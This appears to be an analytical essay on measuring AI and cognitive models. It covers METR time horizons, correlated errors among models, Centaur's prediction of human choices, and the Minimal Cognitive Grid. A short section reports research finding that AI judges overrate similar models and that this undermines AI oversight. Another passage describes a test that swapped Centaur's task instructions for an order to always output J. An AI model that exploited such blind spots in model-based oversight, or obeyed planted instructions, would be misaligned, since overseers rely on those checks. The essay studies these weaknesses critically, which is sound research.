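METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes human professionals. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals to do tasks, most of them in software, and usually takes the geometric mean of their times, counting only successful attempts. If one expert finishes in one hour, another finishes in four and a third gives up, the task counts as two hours long. METR then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.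 The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. Six months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. In a note, METR (2026) warns that many people overstate the precision of time horizons, and explains that the horizon is not how long an AI can work alone, since models usually finish much faster than people. This speed is welcome in a tool, but it would be a serious failure in an ACT-R model of a programmer, which has to predict how long each step takes the programmer.

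Because the calculation leaves out failed human attempts, a time horizon can't show whether models get stuck on the same tasks as people. It also doesn't show the pattern of the model's own failures. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a two-hour task can't assume that each attempt has an even chance of success, because on many tasks a second attempt would fail like the first.

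### Why capability evaluators need error patterns too

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. One always fails the same tenth of the questions, while the other has a 10% chance of failing any question on any attempt. The first will answer 90% of the questions correctly four times in a row, but the second will do so for only about 66% (0.9⁴). A company that needs a job done every day would want to know which model it was buying.

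Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on every one of four attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on the usual score but by 29.4 points on this stricter measure (63.0% against 92.4%). On average, about half of the models' failures on it came from questions they got wrong every time, and the other half from questions they sometimes got right.

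Error patterns can also show developers what to fix. About 73% of the wrong answers came from mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects. Letting a model reason for longer does little to prevent these mistakes, though it helps with arithmetic. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score on the stricter measure fell by 42.4 points for mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 points for vision.

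Different models often failed on the same question, too. In 122 of the 136 groups, at least two models each failed at least once, and in 83 of those 122, a single question accounted for at least half of the failed attempts. A second model is less useful as a backup when both tend to fail on the same questions.

### When one model marks another

Shared errors matter even more when one model judges another. Developers increasingly use language models to grade answers and label training data because people are slow and expensive. Without an answer key, a model may accept a wrong answer that it would also have given.

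Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 four-choice questions correctly, and marks another model by checking whether their answers match. The other model gets 60 right, including 55 of the judge's 80. That leaves 15 questions that both get wrong. If they choose the same wrong option on 9 of these, the judge will mark 64 answers correct, 4 too many. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, they would agree on 5, and the total would be the correct 60. A model that got all 100 right would receive only 80, because the judge would mark its answers wrong on the 20 questions the judge got wrong.

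The 9 out of 15 in this example is the 60% rate that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found on one large collection of tests. The paper also found both distortions, with judges overrating models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrating more accurate ones.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues studied free-text answers in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, starts with the probability that two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. If one model gives 0.7 to the right option and 0.3 to a wrong one, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4 to the same two options, they would agree with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. If their errors were spread evenly over three wrong options, the probability would be 0.46. CAPA corrects for chance as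 kappa does, so if every question were like this it would be (0.54 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.15. If the second model had put its 0.4 on a different wrong option, CAPA would be about −0.07.

The researchers took 8,707 questions that made sense with or without answer options. They used the multiple-choice versions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Their marks correlated with the models' similarity to them at 0.84 on average.

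Much of the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it receives could reflect accuracy, since more accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although their multiple-choice accuracies were 41% and 51%. Choosing a judge from a different company may not solve the problem, because the correlation held for similar models in general.

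Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. The models' mistakes were more alike in the more accurate bands. Some of this may come from faulty answer keys. As models improve, a growing share of their supposed errors will be right answers that the key marks wrong, and good models will agree on those. But if the trend is real, models will become worse at catching one another's mistakes as people come to depend on them more.

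Similarity also matters when a weaker model labels the data used to train a stronger one. In 12 pairs of models across 15 tasks, this training raised the stronger model's accuracy by 7.4 points on average, from 75.1%. The stronger model gained more when the two models' errors differed. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but only −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy, so similarity by itself is a fairly weak guide to choosing a model to label the data.

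Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. They estimate that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which agrees with a standard formula:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

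With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the researchers ignored the shared errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find the judges' common mistakes before relying on their votes.

Switching to another kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a different type of automated judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Its data can't show whether the cause is shared training, unstated marking conventions or something else. The problem is less serious in *Humanity's First Exam* because its grader had reference answers. A second model reviewed the answers the grader had rejected and flagged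 only 3% as possibly right, but that review couldn't reveal wrong answers the grader had accepted.

### Choosing what to measure

A hospital choosing between two diagnostic programs can start by comparing their accuracy on cases with known diagnoses. If it wants the program to check its doctors, it also needs to know how often the program and the doctors are wrong on the same cases. If a doctor and a program each misdiagnose 10% of cases, they will both be wrong on 1% if their errors are independent, but on 10% if they fail on the same cases. The program is more useful as a check when its mistakes are less like the doctor's.

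A publisher trying out exam questions on a simulated pupil needs the simulation to miss the questions that real pupils miss and to choose the same wrong answers. A simulation that was more accurate than the pupils would be less useful.

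## The case for predicting human behaviour across many tasks

A simulated pupil that chooses the same wrong answers as real pupils is useful to a publisher however it arrives at them. Some psychologists similarly judge models of the mind by how well they predict what people do, including their mistakes, and want each model to do this for as many tasks as possible. Prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose between gambles, falls short of this standard because it doesn't cover how people learn, plan or explore.

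Testing a model on many tasks also makes it harder to match human behaviour by tinkering. A researcher can usually find a mechanism that fits one experiment, but a mechanism invented to explain how people forget digits will probably fail to predict how they gamble. An older proposal, the "cognitive decathlon", would have judged competing models on their combined results in ten experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes its tests as the equivalent of 16 cognitive decathlons, all won by one model, Centaur.

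### How Centaur learned from human choices

To build Centaur, researchers trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on Psych-101, a data set they assembled from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which keys they pressed and any feedback they received.

The researchers left Llama's parameters unchanged and trained a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Wherever a person had responded, the model gave a probability to each possible response, and training adjusted the new parameters to reduce the negative log-likelihood of the response the person gave. Training ignored the model's predictions of the rest of the text, even where that text stated the correct answer.

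This objective is enough to teach a model human errors, even if nobody labels which responses are errors. Suppose 20% of people wrongly report a match for a certain letter in the 2-back task. A model that gives the wrong key a probability of 20% has an average score of 0.50 on those responses, where lower is better. A model that gives the right key a probability of 99% scores 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 for a coin toss. A model gets the best possible score when the probability it gives each response equals the share of people who make it, so training penalizes a model for being right more reliably than people are.

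The model can't learn when an error is likely unless something in the transcript predicts it. For example, if people confuse letters that appeared recently, the transcript shows which letters those were. But if someone presses the wrong key because of a noise in the corridor, which the transcript doesn't record, the model can learn only how common such slips are.

Training Centaur on human behaviour in experiments, including people's mistakes, did not make it less capable overall or more prone to human mistakes in general. On CogBench, a set of tests based on psychology experiments, it scored higher than Llama on all six measures of performance, although three of the gains were small enough to be due to chance. It also scored higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common human falsehoods.

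### Tests on new people and new tasks

The builders trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They then tried experiments that were not in Psych-101. These are the average negative log-likelihoods per response, where lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
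| New task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur gave a geometric average of about 64% probability to the response the person made, compared with 57% for the specialist models. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments that had a specialist model. However, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this comparison puts specialist models at a disadvantage, because researchers usually fit them to each individual, but here each model used the same settings for everyone.

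In the original task, people chose a spaceship, landed on a planet and asked an alien for treasure. The new cover story replaced the spaceship with a magic carpet. Centaur's success suggests that it had not simply memorised phrases about spaceships, but the choices and rewards worked the same way as before.

To test Centaur on a new structure, its builders used a game with three options, having trained it on games with two options or more than three. The specialist model, whose settings came from a two-option game, scored 0.98. That is not far from the 1.10 that guessing would give, so beating it was not much of an achievement. The improvement over Llama is better evidence that Centaur had learned something it could transfer.

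Logical reasoning was further from the training data, since Psych-101 contains no experiments on it. Centaur's builders also tested it on six other kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games, and report that it captured behaviour in all of them. In one of the six, a long sequential decision task, its advantage over Llama was not statistically significant (p = 0.144).

One test checked whether Centaur shared a human weakness. Volunteers had predicted the moves of other people much better than those of an artificial player with matching statistics. Centaur did too, with 64% accuracy for human moves and 35% for artificial ones. A model that was simply good at finding patterns might have predicted both equally well.

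### Changing the instructions

The best-known challenge came from Zhejiang University in China. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked whether Centaur understood its tasks or had learned to exploit statistical cues in the transcripts. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what the person saw, chose and received.
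- They removed everything except the keys the person had pressed.
- They kept the record but replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quoted the new instruction as "Please choose option A", but the published wording was about the letter J. A model that followed the published instruction would have given almost no probability to any other key, so it would have scored very badly whenever the person had pressed a different one.

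Centaur did not follow the false instruction. It still predicted people's choices better than the specialist models on all four tasks, and better than Llama on two, both with that instruction and with no instruction. Given only the keys, it beat the specialist models on two tasks. But it did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of the information the researchers had removed.

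Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. Its response to the false instruction to output J is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Centaur was trained to predict participants, not to obey orders. The record below the instruction showed someone pressing other keys as well, which is good evidence that this person was not following it. The people whose choices served as the standard had read the original instructions instead. A better test would give the false instruction to volunteers too. They would presumably press J from the first trial, and a good model of people should predict that.

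The result from the version with only the keys is harder to dismiss. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. A model that knows only this about the task scores 0.50, well below the 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns, and that Centaur did worse than specialist models on some tasks when it could not see earlier choices.

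Some of the original results also support this. For two experiments, Centaur's builders estimated a noise ceiling, the best score any model could achieve given how much people's answers vary. Centaur exceeded the ceiling because it could use a person's earlier answers, which the estimate did not account for. When it had to predict each answer separately, it only matched the specialist models, at about half the ceiling.

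### What the models use

A larger study gives a more favourable picture. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on 27 experiments, removing more of the text at each step. They measured the share of the models' advantage over guessing that survived:

retention = (guessing score − score after removal) / (guessing score − original score)

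The guessing score is ln k for k options. With two options and an original score of 0.44, a retention of 0.84 would mean the score had worsened only to 0.48. Retention averaged 0.84 without instructions, which agrees with what Liu and Ding found. But when Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what people saw and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", retention fell to −0.12. With only the choices and a minimal instruction, it was −0.26.

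On average, then, earlier choices alone were not enough to predict behaviour. A model that merely lacked information could still guess and score zero, so the negative scores mean that the altered text must also have misled the models into confident errors. Part of the fall may have come from the text being unlike their training data. Even so, the criticism that these models only follow patterns of key presses seems too broad, because they make little use of the instructions but a lot of use of what happened on each trial.

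The Centaur team has not answered the Zhejiang test directly. Live Science asked them about it but had received no reply by publication. Before the critique appeared, Binz had said that the model "needs to be externally validated by the research community" (quoted by Whalen in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*).

The closest available answer comes from a later test on Psych-201, a successor dataset with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur's training improved its predictions on unseen tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This is evidence against pure memorisation, but it does not show whether Centaur uses the task instructions.

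Oh and Gobet's results on new tasks were more mixed. On familiar experiments, their eight main models all scored between 0.51 and 0.54, about as well as their copy of Centaur. On 18 new experiments, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.79 to 1.03. Only three of the 14 trained models beat the best untrained one on the new experiments, although all 14 had beaten it on the familiar ones. A good score on 160 experiments is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will do on a new one, particularly if the model is small.

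### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

Most of these scores measure one-step prediction. The model is given everything a person has done so far, predicts the next choice, and is then given the person's actual choice before predicting again. A model meant to stand in for a volunteer instead has to base each new choice on its own earlier choices and their results.

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still behave very differently from that person when it plays by itself. Suppose one slot machine pays out more often for the first 50 of 100 trials, and another pays out more often for the last 50. A person might stay with the first machine for 55 trials and then switch for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice would be wrong only once in 99 predictions, but it would never switch machines if it played by itself.

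Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur alone on a task like this. It switched less clearly than it should have, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end. Llama was worse than Centaur at predicting single choices but switched more naturally. The comparison was with a simple learning model, not people.

In a second task, people explore more when they have more turns left to benefit from what they learn, but Centaur did not show this effect. Its builders had run it alone on the same task and found that it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points for Centaur, 52.8 for people). The two findings are compatible because a player can earn a normal total while exploring at the wrong times.

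The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101. People have to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. They sometimes keep using the old rule, and sometimes abandon the correct one. Centaur made both mistakes, but far more often than people do.

### Uses that need only prediction

Namazova and colleagues do not think a simulator has to explain anything. They compare it with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. By that standard, a program that reliably behaves like a volunteer would be useful for trying out experiments even if nobody knew how it worked.

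The longest-running example comes from chess. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tried to predict which move a player of a given strength would make, including bad moves. The usual way to weaken a chess program is to limit how far ahead it looks. When they did this to Stockfish, a leading program, it became worse at predicting people's moves. The strongest version was the best predictor of players at almost every level, even weak ones, so the weakened versions were evidently making different mistakes from the ones people make.

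Their alternative, Maia, learned from chess games between people on the website Lichess and chose moves without looking ahead. They trained nine versions, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1999. Each version predicted moves best for players near the level it had trained on, which neither Stockfish nor a program that had learned by playing itself could do. They also trained a separate network to predict when a player was about to blunder.

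Later versions of Maia have improved steadily. *Maia-2* combined the skill levels in one model, and the third version, described in *Chessformer* (2026), predicts 57.1% of moves, compared with 55.9% for the best earlier system. This is impressive because a player typically has more than 30 legal moves. But the figure includes obvious moves that any decent program would find, so it doesn't show how many blunders Maia predicts.

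Predicting the most likely move is also different from playing like a person. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest divide equally among six mistakes. Maia's top prediction should be the best move, so if it always played that prediction, it would never make a mistake there, though 60% of players do. To imitate a player, it has to pick moves at random in proportion to their predicted probabilities.

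COGENT (Chi, Davies and colleagues, November 2026) simulates people using desktop software, for purposes such as testing interfaces, where designers want to know which button people will try first. Unlike Maia, it has separate modules for functions such as perception and memory, partly inspired by ACT-R, and researchers can edit them. In one demonstration, a simulated user with high initial frustration asked for help after a single failed attempt, while a calmer one tried again and succeeded. One of the three main tests compared COGENT's internal states, such as frustration and effort, with what people reported about their own. COGENT largely reproduced which pairs of states were most closely related, but not the strength of those relationships. The other two tests compared its actions with people's.

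Given the same screens as people, COGENT chose exactly the recorded action 59.8% of the time. An ordinary computer-using agent told to imitate a user managed 53.7%. In another test, on 43 tasks, the agents acted for themselves. The researchers counted how many changes would turn an agent's sequence of actions into a person's, as a share of the sequence's length, and then divided by the average difference between two people on the same task:

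human-normalised gap = agent–human distance / human–human distance

A gap of 1 means that the agent differs from people as much as they differ from one another. If an agent's distance from people is 0.6, the gap is 3 on a task where people's distance from one another is 0.2, but only 1.2 where it is 0.5. Unusual behaviour therefore raises the gap most on tasks that nearly everyone does in the same way.

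COGENT's average gap was 2.02, compared with 2.15 for the agent told to imitate a user. An agent that made about as many language model calls as COGENT and took a majority vote on each action had a gap of 1.89. None of these differences was statistically significant. COGENT chose a more humanlike mix of actions than the others, but all the agents differed from people about twice as much as people differed from one another.

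### From prediction to theory

A broad predictor can also help researchers who want an explanation find where their theories fail. Centaur's builders tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating only to break ties.

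The builders turned this into a small model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the small model did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They then replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules, which produced a theory that a person can read and test. On a measure that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better, the small model improved from 181.7 to 71.7, about level with Centaur's 72.5.

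Oh and Gobet recommend using models like Centaur to estimate how predictable people are on familiar tasks, and so how much a theory still has to explain. They don't regard the models as theories themselves. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) goes further by using AI agents to develop theories from experiments on volunteers simulated by Centaur, but it still tested those theories in ten experiments with real people.

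Centaur's breadth also differs from that of a cognitive architecture such as ACT-R, which has to explain many tasks with the same few mechanisms. Centaur's training adjusted roughly 100 million parameters, about ten for every choice in Psych-101. Testing it on new people guards against simple memorisation, but with that many parameters it could in principle handle each kind of task separately.

Researchers would need to test the same people on different tasks to find out whether one process causes errors in both memory and gambling. If it does, people who make many memory errors should tend to make many gambling errors, and a unified model should predict a person's gambling errors from their memory errors. Neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 can be used to test this, because each person appears in only one experiment.

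## The case for inspecting mechanism as well as behaviour

Centaur was trained to give high probabilities to the choices people had made, so its choices would probably have come to resemble theirs whatever went on inside it. Da Pelo and colleagues think researchers have read too much into the resemblance. They warn against the "ascription fallacy", in which researchers explain a machine's output with the theory that explains the same output from a person.

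They still count behaviour, including errors, as evidence, but they want researchers to judge the mechanism separately and give it as much weight as everything else combined.

A model can be called functional if it reproduces what a mind does, and structural if it also reproduces how the mind does it. Most models fall somewhere in between, and none can be completely structural. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener remarked in 1945 that the best model of a cat would be another cat, preferably the same one. A modeller therefore has to choose how much of the mind's detail to copy.

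*Analyzing the Explanatory Power of Bionic Systems With the Minimal Cognitive Grid* (Lieto, 2022) gives an example from Newell and Simon's work. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a digit, and the solver knows that D is 5. Newell and Simon's program worked out T, then E, R and A, because that order never required it to keep several possibilities in memory at once. People find the letters in roughly the same order. This is evidence that people also work one step at a time with a small short-term memory, even though the program was nothing like a brain.

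### The two-step task

Da Pelo and colleagues tested their argument on the game of spaceships, planets and aliens that Centaur's builders had used. The game is a version of the two-step task, which *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced with abstract symbols instead of a story. On each trial, the player chooses one of two spaceships, lands on one of two planets, and then chooses one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Each spaceship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. The chance of treasure from each alien drifts slowly, so players have to keep learning.

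Suppose rocket A usually flies to the red planet and rocket B to the blue one. A player takes A, unexpectedly lands on the blue planet, and gets treasure there. A player who simply repeats whatever led to a reward will take A again. Psychologists call this strategy model-free, because it needs no knowledge of how the game works. A model-based player will switch to B, which is more likely to lead back to the blue planet. This player calculates

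value of a rocket = 0.7 × chance of treasure from the best alien on its usual planet + 0.3 × chance from the best alien on the other planet

If the best alien on the blue planet gives treasure 60% of the time and the best on the red planet 40%, B is worth 0.54 and A 0.46.

Daw and colleagues found signs of both strategies in the choices of 17 people. In the model that fitted their choices best, the median weight was 61% on the model-free strategy and 39% on the model-based one, but the weights varied widely from person to person.

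### Matching Centaur's score with extra information

Da Pelo and colleagues asked whether general language models could predict people's choices in this task about as well as Centaur, without Centaur's training on human data. They gave each of five models a file about the game, and software retrieved the relevant entry before every answer. For each of 300 human decisions, they collected 150 answers from each model and treated the share of answers that matched the person's choice as the model's probability for that choice.

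The five models' average negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better, ranged from 0.54 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.58 for DeepSeek-R1. Centaur's published score was 0.51. All five models did better than the specialist model and the version of Llama that Centaur had beaten. In an approximate test, the difference between Llama 4 Maverick and Centaur was not significant (p ≈ 0.095), but the other four models did significantly worse than Centaur.

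The problem is that the file listed which aliens would give treasure on each trial, and the models were instructed to base their choices on that information. Human players have to guess it from earlier trials. Since people tend to find the more generous aliens, a player who can see where the treasure is will match human choices more often than chance.

As a control, the researchers then removed the current trial's outcomes from the file. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose to 0.669, and GPT-5.1's rose from 0.55 to 0.688. Guessing would give 0.693. Llama 4 Maverick lost about 84% of its advantage over guessing, and GPT-5.1 lost about 96%.

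The control badly weakens the claim that Centaur's result is easy to reproduce, because Centaur had to predict each choice before the outcome appeared. It weakens the argument about mechanism less, because the models came close to Centaur's score using information that no human player had. A good score can therefore come from a process very unlike a person's.

The probabilities are also doubtful, because the researchers used a setting at which language models nearly always give their most likely answer. At that setting, a model that gives one rocket a probability of 60% would choose it almost every time, so the share of 150 answers in which it chose that rocket is a poor estimate of the model's own probability. Centaur's score, by contrast, came directly from its probabilities. Da Pelo and colleagues say the comparison is only descriptive.

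Da Pelo and colleagues made a similar argument about brain scans. Centaur's builders had reported that training on human choices made its internal activity better at predicting people's brain activity during the two-step task. Da Pelo and colleagues asked three general models to write down the expected activity in 14 brain regions after each choice. The average correlation between a model's figures and those from people ranged from 0.86 to 0.93.

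But the instructions included an example of typical activity for each of the two steps. The two examples correlate at about 0.89, so a model could have scored highly by copying one of them every time. Da Pelo and colleagues accept that copying may explain part of the result, and conclude that a high correlation across regions is weak evidence of a brain-like process. That is reasonable, but Centaur's builders had predicted how activity within each region changed during the task, which a model could not do by copying a fixed example. The experiment therefore does little to challenge their finding.

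### How the Minimal Cognitive Grid works

To judge mechanism and behaviour together, Da Pelo and colleagues use the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which Antonio Lieto, one of the team, proposed in a 2021 book. Lieto adapted it from seven dimensions that the roboticist Barbara Webb had used to compare robots with animals. It has three parts:

- **Functional/structural ratio** compares the parts of a system that only reproduce a function with those that use the mechanism in the reference theory.
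- **Generality** is the range of abilities the system covers.
- **Performance match** is how closely its accuracy, errors and response times resemble people's.

Errors are therefore part of one dimension for judging a model. Lieto cautions that a system could match people's accuracy, errors and timing and still not be a structural model.

For the structural part, researchers list the mechanisms that a theory requires and give them weights that add up to 1. S is the total weight of the mechanisms the system has. The ratio and the score derived from it are

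ratio = (1 − S) / (S + 0.01)

structure score = 1 / (1 + ratio)

The 0.01 prevents division by zero. Da Pelo and colleagues require four mechanisms for the two-step task:

| Mechanism | Weight | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Updating estimates after each reward | 1/3 | 0 |
| Planning from knowledge of where the rockets go | 1/3 | 0 |
| Keeping the first choice in memory until the reward | 1/6 | 1 |
| A memory limit of about three or four items | 1/6 | 0 |

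The structure score, S, is 1/6, or about 0.17, so the ratio is 4.72. A model with a ratio above 1 counts as more functional than structural.

The researchers score generality by averaging four cognitive abilities and giving that average the same weight as sensory and motor ability. Centaur gets full marks for quantitative knowledge, reasoning and language, but none for vision, the fourth cognitive ability, or for sensory and motor ability. Its score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0, which the paper gives as 0.37.

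Bringsjord, Bello and Oswald (2024) think a list of abilities is not enough. Their extended version of the grid, described in *The Minimal Cognitive Grid+, Universal Cognition and Perceptual Performance*, also measures how information passes between those abilities.

Performance match is a weighted average of three scores:

accuracy score = 1 / (1 + |model's result − human result|)

error score = share of benchmarks on which the model's error pattern is judged humanlike

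time score = 1 / (1 + |model's time − human time| / human time)

The two-step task has no simple right answers, so Da Pelo and colleagues used negative log-likelihood instead of accuracy. Centaur scored 0.51, and a standard model that mixes the two strategies, with settings based on other people's choices, scored 0.58. The difference of 0.07 gives an accuracy score of 0.93.

The error score counts reliance on the model-free strategy as the human mistake. When Centaur played by itself, its simulated players varied in their reliance on this strategy much as people do, so it scored 1.

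Centaur's builders reported that people took longer over choices that Centaur was less certain about, but Da Pelo and colleagues object that this uncertainty is calculated from Centaur's choice probabilities. It is therefore not independent evidence about how long a mental process takes.

The average of the accuracy and error scores is about 0.96, and the total is

0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42

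### Problems with the score

The accuracy formula works for a share of correct answers but not for a negative log-likelihood, which already measures how well a model predicts people. It lowered Centaur's score because Centaur predicted people better than the reference model did. By this formula, a coin toss would score 0.90, while a model that predicted every human choice with certainty would score only 0.63. The flaw lowers Centaur's total by less than 0.01, but it makes the accuracy score useless for comparing models.

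The error score is a yes-or-no judgement, although Lieto wrote in 2022 that all three parts of the grid allow graded ratings. A model that shares most human errors and a model that barely passes would both get 1. For Centaur, the judgement is also based on the spread of strategies among players, not on whether the model made errors on the same trials as any particular person.

Model-free choices may not even be mistakes here, since it may be sensible to avoid the effort of planning when planning gains so little. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated players with a wide range of settings and found that relying more on planning brought virtually no extra reward in the original task. One reason may be that, as in the example with the two rockets, choosing the better rocket raised the chance of treasure only from 46% to 54%.

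The list of mechanisms also depends on a theory, that people combine a model-free learner with a model-based planner. In the study that introduced the task, Daw and colleagues expected activity in the ventral striatum, a brain area involved in learning from rewards, to follow the model-free strategy alone, but it reflected both strategies, in proportions that matched people's choices. They concluded that the two might be more integrated than the usual theory held. If they are right, a model could score lower for lacking a division that the brain doesn't have.

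Da Pelo and colleagues also judged Centaur's mechanisms mostly from its design. They gave it 0 for updating estimates because its parameters stay fixed during the game. But the reference model's parameters also stay fixed when it predicts new people, and only its stored estimates of each option's value change. Centaur reads about every reward in the transcript, so its internal activity could carry similar estimates. They gave Centaur 0 for planning because it has no explicit table of where the rockets go, but a network can hold such information without a table. To find out, researchers would have to look for these quantities in Centaur's internal activity and test whether altering them changes its choices.

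Da Pelo and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on the choice of weights, which could be criticised as arbitrary. They raised and lowered each weight by 30% and rescaled the others. They also changed the weights of the mechanisms and the three main parts together. Centaur's total stayed between 0.32 and 0.51, and its structure score never rose above 0.22, so moderately different weights wouldn't make it count as a structural model.

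However, the analysis did not vary the yes-or-no judgements, which affect the total more. Changing the error score from 1 to 0 would lower the total to about 0.30, and giving Centaur credit for planning would raise it to about 0.59. Either change alone would put the total outside the reported range.

Combining the three scores in a weighted sum also lets broad abilities and a good match to behaviour make up for missing mechanisms, which Da Pelo and colleagues say should not happen. A system with none of the required mechanisms could still score about 0.5, higher than Centaur's score, if it did perfectly on everything else. Reporting the three scores separately would avoid this.

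### The grid applied to analogies

*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) used the same method to compare programs that work with analogies and metaphors. The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) matches the relations in one situation to those in another. For example, it can match heat flowing along a bar to water flowing through a pipe. CogSketch applies SME to drawings. METCL interprets a metaphor such as "my lawyer is a shark" by combining the two concepts and keeping the properties that fit.

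They took four required mechanisms from the theory behind SME and two from a rival theory that treats metaphors as statements about categories. This is fairer than using one theory, but it means that a program faithful to either cannot get full marks. SME has all four mechanisms from its own theory and still scores only about 0.6 for structure. The results were as follows:

| System | Structure | Generality | Performance match | Total |
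|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogSketch | 0.606 | 0.125 | 0.923 | 0.565 |
| SME | 0.606 | 0.063 | 0.923 | 0.549 |
| METCL | 0.407 | 0.125 | 0.714 | 0.413 |
| Language models (average) | 0.109 | 0.500 | 0.578 | 0.324 |

The best evidence about errors comes from Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete a visual pattern. SME and CogSketch together solved 44 of 48 problems, and the four they missed were among the six that people find hardest. Four misses chosen at random would all be among those six only about once in 13,000 times. Their error score is 1 because of this match, though it doesn't show whether they chose the same wrong answers as people.

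Llama did worse as the same kind of puzzle became more complex, and the paper describes this as similar to both people and SME. Yet the paper's table classifies Llama's error pattern as unlike people's, which gives Llama a performance match of 0.436. If the table had classified the pattern as like people's, Llama would have scored 0.935, slightly above SME. This one classification therefore more than halves Llama's score, although language models would have the lowest average in the table either way.

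A model can also score higher when data on its errors are missing. Flan-T5, a language model from Google, answered 45% of one set of story questions correctly, compared with 85.7% for people. There were no data on its errors, so its performance match was based on accuracy alone and came to 0.711. A GPT-4 model came much closer to people on another set, with 89.1% against 96%, but its performance match was only 0.468 because the researchers judged its errors to be unlike human ones.

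Some of the evidence was detailed enough for a graded score. In puzzles about strings of letters, 39% of people's errors came from applying a plausible rule that the puzzle's author had not intended, compared with 22% of GPT-4's errors and 6% of GPT-3's. GPT-4 was closer to people than GPT-3 was, but a yes-or-no score can't show by how much.

Donvito and Lieto found that language models overtook METCL, 0.496 to 0.440, when they weighted the three parts equally and gave less importance to sensing and moving. They call this result paradoxical and see it as a reason to keep the original weights. They also say that the language models' low structural scores help validate the grid, because they expected those scores to be low. But a ranking that influences the choice of weights can't also be independent evidence that the weights are right.

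### Testing a mechanism by changing the conditions

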